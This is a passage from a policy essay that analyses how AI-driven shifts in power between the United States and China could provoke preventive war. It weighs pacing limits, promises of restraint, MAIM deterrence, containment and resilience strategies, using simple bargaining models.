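Other countries complicate the bargain too. A state that weakens itself to satisfy one rival becomes weaker relative to every other state, and in Chadefaux's three-state model this can make war the better choice. If the United States slowed its AI development to reassure China, it would lose ground to any country that had not agreed to do the same. Domestic opponents may also resist such concessions. Many in Japan's army and right wing saw the 1930 follow-up to the Washington treaty as treason, and that year someone tried to assassinate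 the prime minister who had signed it.

### Pacing proposals and the talks of 2026

On 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, the limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman mainly wanted to keep humans in control of AI, but the limits could also affect the balance of power.

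The effect would depend on how the limits worked. If every developer had to pause at the same level of ability, the lagging state could catch up and would have less to fear. Slowing every developer by the same proportion would preserve the lead but give the lagging state longer to adapt. Limits that covered only American companies would reassure China at first, but they could let China take the lead, and then the United States would have reason to fear the future.

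The governments have agreed on much less. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump said they agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails," without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should remain "always under human control." US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but according to the Voice of America, no written statement released after the talks mentioned this.

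A channel for communicating about incidents could stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. Human control over military decisions could also make an accidental war less likely. But neither measure limits how powerful either country's AI becomes, so the lagging state would still have its reason to attack.

### Promising restraint

The leading state could keep its power and try to convince its rival that it won't abuse that power. Patell and Guest study how the United States might do this if its adversaries feared that AI would let it threaten their survival. They adapt a game that Fearon used to study threats.

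The leading state is either restrained or aggressive, and only it knows which. It sends a signal of its intentions, and its rival then decides whether to attack. An attack lowers each side's payoff by c. If there is no attack, the leading state gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to dominate its rival. Domination raises an aggressive state's payoff by V_D and leaves a restrained state's payoff unchanged. It lowers the rival's payoff by V_B, which is more than c.

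Suppose the signal is a public promise, and breaking it would cost the leading state m. An aggressive state will keep its word if

V_D ≤ m.

If restrained and aggressive states make the same promise, the rival can't tell from it which kind of state it faces. The rival can still stay at peace if neither kind would gain by breaking the promise.

It is hard to make m large enough. The usual penalty for a government that breaks a promise is a damaged reputation. But American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States benefited, and a state that dominated all others might no longer care what they thought of it.

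The leading state could instead accept a loss right away to demonstrate its good intentions, for example by destroying some of its weapons. This fails if the loss is the same whatever the state does later. With c = 1 and V_D = 10, a restrained state would accept a loss of at most 1 to avoid an attack. An aggressive one would accept up to 11, because it would also get the chance to dominate. Patell and Guest show that such a signal cannot separate the two, since an aggressive state will accept any loss that a restrained one would.

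A deposit that the state loses only if it breaks its promise works better. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. If the United States attacked its rival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. The condition is again V_D ≤ m, but the penalty no longer depends on anyone's opinion of the United States. But a deposit that seems huge today might be trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed, and a state strong enough to dominate its rival might also be able to take the chips back.

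### When intentions can change

Even a sincere government cannot speak for its successors, and great power might change its own aims. Suppose a restrained state will become aggressive with probability p before it gains its advantage, and that the promise would not then hold it back. By waiting, the rival risks an expected loss of pV_B, compared with a certain loss of c if it attacks. It therefore keeps the peace only if

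p ≤ c/V_B.

For example, if the rival would lose 1 by attacking and 10 by being dominated, it will tolerate up to a 10% chance that its opponent turns aggressive. If the chance is 1% each year, the cumulative chance will exceed this limit in the eleventh year. A promise is therefore more useful if the lead is temporary, because it only has to last until the rival catches up. The rival will also tolerate a higher risk if attacking is more dangerous. If an attack would probably lead to nuclear war, so that the rival would lose 9 instead of 1, the limit would be 90%.

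Patell and Guest note that a rival unsure of US intentions might also doubt whether AI can provide a decisive advantage at all, or whether the United States is on track to gain one. Suppose it puts the chance of each at 50%, and the chance that the United States would use such an advantage against it at 30%. The overall danger is then 7.5%, below the 10% limit. If new evidence raised the chance that the United States was on track to 90%, the danger would rise to 13.5%. To bring it back to 10%, the United States would have to convince its rival that the chance it would use its advantage was no more than about 22%. A state that reveals more about its lead therefore has to make a more convincing promise of restraint.

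A promise to respect a rival's survival also leaves out much of what the rival may fear. In the illustration, a lagging state that expected its opponent to dominate it would need all of today's benefits and a guaranteed third of the benefits in every later period for peace to be as good as war. Survival alone would not be enough unless war were much more destructive. The leading state would also have to promise not to use its strength to get better terms on trade, territory or influence, and that promise is much harder to define and keep.

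### Removing the option to dominate

The most reassuring promise is one that the leading state cannot break. Patell and Guest call such a promise a foreclosure guarantee. For instance, American developers might build AI systems that cannot design certain weapons, or that refuse to help anyone attack another country's sovereignty.

Developers do not yet know how to make models refuse reliably. A rival would also need to confirm that every known American system had these limits and that no secret system lacked them. Even a system that met these conditions could make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons, or help build a successor without the same limits. Developers could try to make each generation pass its restrictions on to the next, but this might prevent them from correcting a dangerous mistake.

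Weapons might be easier to restrict than general-purpose models. Patell and Guest discuss "active shields," the engineer Eric Drexler's idea for weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. Such a weapon would have to recognize an attack even while its owner and its owner's enemies were both trying to fool it. A weapon that shuts down when it enters a rival's territory would be simpler, because it would only have to detect its location. Either kind would reassure a rival only if the United States had few unrestricted weapons left.

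Some measures could backfire by revealing too much. Patell and Guest propose more congressional oversight of secret programs to develop weapons with AI. They acknowledge that announcing such rules might lead other countries to think these weapons were coming, creating some risk of the preventive attack the rules were meant to avoid. They expect the benefits to outweigh this risk because new rules would be only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

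### Threatening to sabotage a bid for dominance

The lagging state could also try to stop the shift by threatening to attack. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Rivals would sabotage any state's aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence, and because each state would expect this, none would try.

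The reasoning is similar to that in the models of visible arming. In their example, the threat worked if every attack succeeded and the rival detected at least 75% of programs. If sabotage succeeded only 80% of the time and did no other harm, the rival would have to detect about 94% of programs. If sabotage succeeded less than 75% of the time, even perfect detection would not deter the builder.

AI's commercial value makes deterrence harder still. A company may train a larger model for its customers whether or not its government expects a military advantage. The state therefore loses little by trying for one, so a rival must threaten damage that the state would regret, such as the loss of expensive data centers.

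To make these threats less dangerous, Hendrycks and colleagues recommend that states make clear to each other how they might escalate, from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and physical strikes. They also recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people. Finally, they recommend inspections, which could help states distinguish a bid for dominance from ordinary uses of AI and avoid attacking a harmless project.

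### Detection, red lines and escalation

Without good inspections, false alarms would be common. Suppose one large AI project in 50 is a real bid for dominance, and that intelligence services identify 90% of these but also raise the alarm over 5% of ordinary projects. About 73% of alarms would then be false. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly hit ordinary projects, and its rival would learn that holding back did not protect it.

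A clear red line would help a state show that it was serious. But in the Perry World House collection, Karl Mueller points out that an opponent can safely go right up to a clear line, while a vaguer threat might keep it further away. Leaders also dislike giving up their freedom to decide, and American and Russian leaders have often failed to enforce their red lines in the past decade. With AI, a developer could stop just short of a forbidden ability and then cross the line too quickly for anyone to respond.

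Michael Mazarr makes a related objection in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. He argues that the threat of attack could encourage a state to go faster, because it might be able to prevent the attack by reaching superintelligence before its rivals struck. Mazarr also disputes the comparison with nuclear deterrence. During the Cold War, each side could retaliate after being attacked, so neither had much reason to strike first. MAIM depends on being ready to strike first, and Mazarr and two colleagues worry that it would create a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," with each side watching the other for a moment that nobody could clearly identify.

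In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, published in AI Frontiers, Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to critics that building superintelligence would create severe tensions with or without MAIM, and that the right measures could turn an existing impulse toward sabotage into stable deterrence. This is a fair reply to anyone who blames MAIM for the motive to attack, since models of shifting power also predict that motive. But their argument does not show that sabotage would work. If a state's AI is spread over hundreds of sites, as Mazarr expects, its rivals could have a strong motive to attack but no threat that would deter it.

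The two sides also disagree about how superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr thinks it will come in many small steps, at different times in different fields, so no state will face complete domination at any single moment. If he is right, states will rarely need the threat. They would need it more if progress were sudden, but would have less time to use it.

### Containment and limited attacks

Limited containment might give a lagging state an option besides trusting its rival or fighting a war. *Hedging for Better Bets* (Yoder, 2019) models a state that is losing power and does not know whether its rival's goals conflict with its own. A hostile rival would behave well until it was strong. Yoder finds that limited containment makes this pretense less worthwhile, so the rival's cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions.

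Suppose a hostile leading state could take something worth 0.3 now, but would reveal its intentions by doing so. If it pretends to be friendly, it can take 0.5 next period, which is worth 0.45 today, so it pretends. If containment reduced the later gain to 0.3, waiting would be worth only 0.27, and the hostile state would take the 0.3 now. A friendly state doesn't want to take anything, so it would keep cooperating, and the lagging state could tell the two apart.

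In Yoder's model, these signals are informative enough to avert preventive war even when the power shift is large. War happens only if the lagging state knows that its rival's goals are incompatible with its own. States with compatible goals still compete more than they need to, because the lagging state has to contain its rival before trusting it.

It is unclear which country would contain the other. China lags in AI and could restrict exports of materials that American chipmakers need. American limits on chip sales to China fit the model only if the United States believes China's overall power is growing faster than its own. Yoder's result also concerns intentions, so it is less helpful if both states mean well today but neither can be sure about future leaders.

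A more forceful option is for the lagging state to slow its rival down with attacks too small to start a war. Schram calls this "hassling" and argues that it can replace a preventive war. Suppose sabotage lowers each side's payoff by 0.02 and permanently reduces the coming fall in the lagging state's chance of winning from 0.12 to 0.06. The lagging state will then accept an offer of 0.96 instead of going to war. The leading state gets 5.96, compared with 4 from war, so it would rather suffer the sabotage than a full attack, although it would do better still by slowing down voluntarily.

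If sabotage only delays the shift, the lagging state has to repeat the sabotage. This would waste a combined 0.04 per period, still much less than the 0.2 that a war would. But each attack carries a small risk that the victim will discover it and retaliate, and that risk adds up over many attacks. Hassling could also fail because, as Schram explains elsewhere, a leading state that expects only limited attacks has less reason to stop extending its lead.

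### Protecting AI without frightening the rival

Mueller groups the ways to prevent an attack on AI development into three approaches. A state can protect its AI so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more attractive to its rival through reassurance and rewards.

Protection has to cover data centers, chip factories, power lines, software and people, because an attacker can choose the weakest of them. The state must also pay for most of it in advance. Retaliation can be cheaper, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces, but it works only if the victim can tell who attacked. Threatening to hit the attacker's AI in return may not be enough, because a state that is losing the race might gladly lose its own AI program if its rival's were destroyed too.

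Mueller thinks rewards work best when the benefits continue for as long as the rival behaves well. A single large payment gives the rival no reason to keep the peace afterward. The United States could, for example, give Chinese companies continuing access to some of its AI technology and withdraw that access after an attack.

These approaches can undermine each other. Sharing technology may make a rival less hostile but better able to attack, and forces designed for retaliation may look like preparations for a first strike. A state also cannot fully protect its data centers while leaving them exposed to reassure its rival, as supporters of MAIM might want. Mueller therefore favors measures that do not threaten anyone, such as backup systems and better ways to identify who is behind a cyberattack.

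Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, develop this into a plan for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and prepare defenses against rivals' AI-enabled weapons. The plan aims to avoid disaster whatever course the AI race takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down. Mazarr proposes a similar plan in which the United States and China would also formally promise not to attack each other's AI.

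The two parts of the Rideout strategy affect the risk of war differently. Making AI harder to attack can prevent a war, but it leaves the lagging state just as afraid of the future. Suppose dispersing American data centers cuts a Chinese attack's chance of success from 90% to 60%. In the illustration, a lagging state that expects a fall of 0.12 attacks only if its chance of success is above about 76%, so dispersal would prevent war. If China expected total domination, however, it would attack at any chance above one in three, and dispersal would not prevent war.

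The lagging state has less reason for that fear when it has defenses against AI-enabled weapons. If China could protect its nuclear forces and military networks well enough to halve the expected fall, from 0.12 to 0.06, it would accept a peaceful settlement. The leading state might therefore be safer if its rival's defenses were stronger, even though this would reduce the advantage it hoped to gain from AI.

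Mueller also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do in a war, because that could make an insecure rival expect a larger shift than is coming. The American government has only limited influence over how people see the technology. AI companies have more, and they can attract investment by making it sound as powerful as possible.
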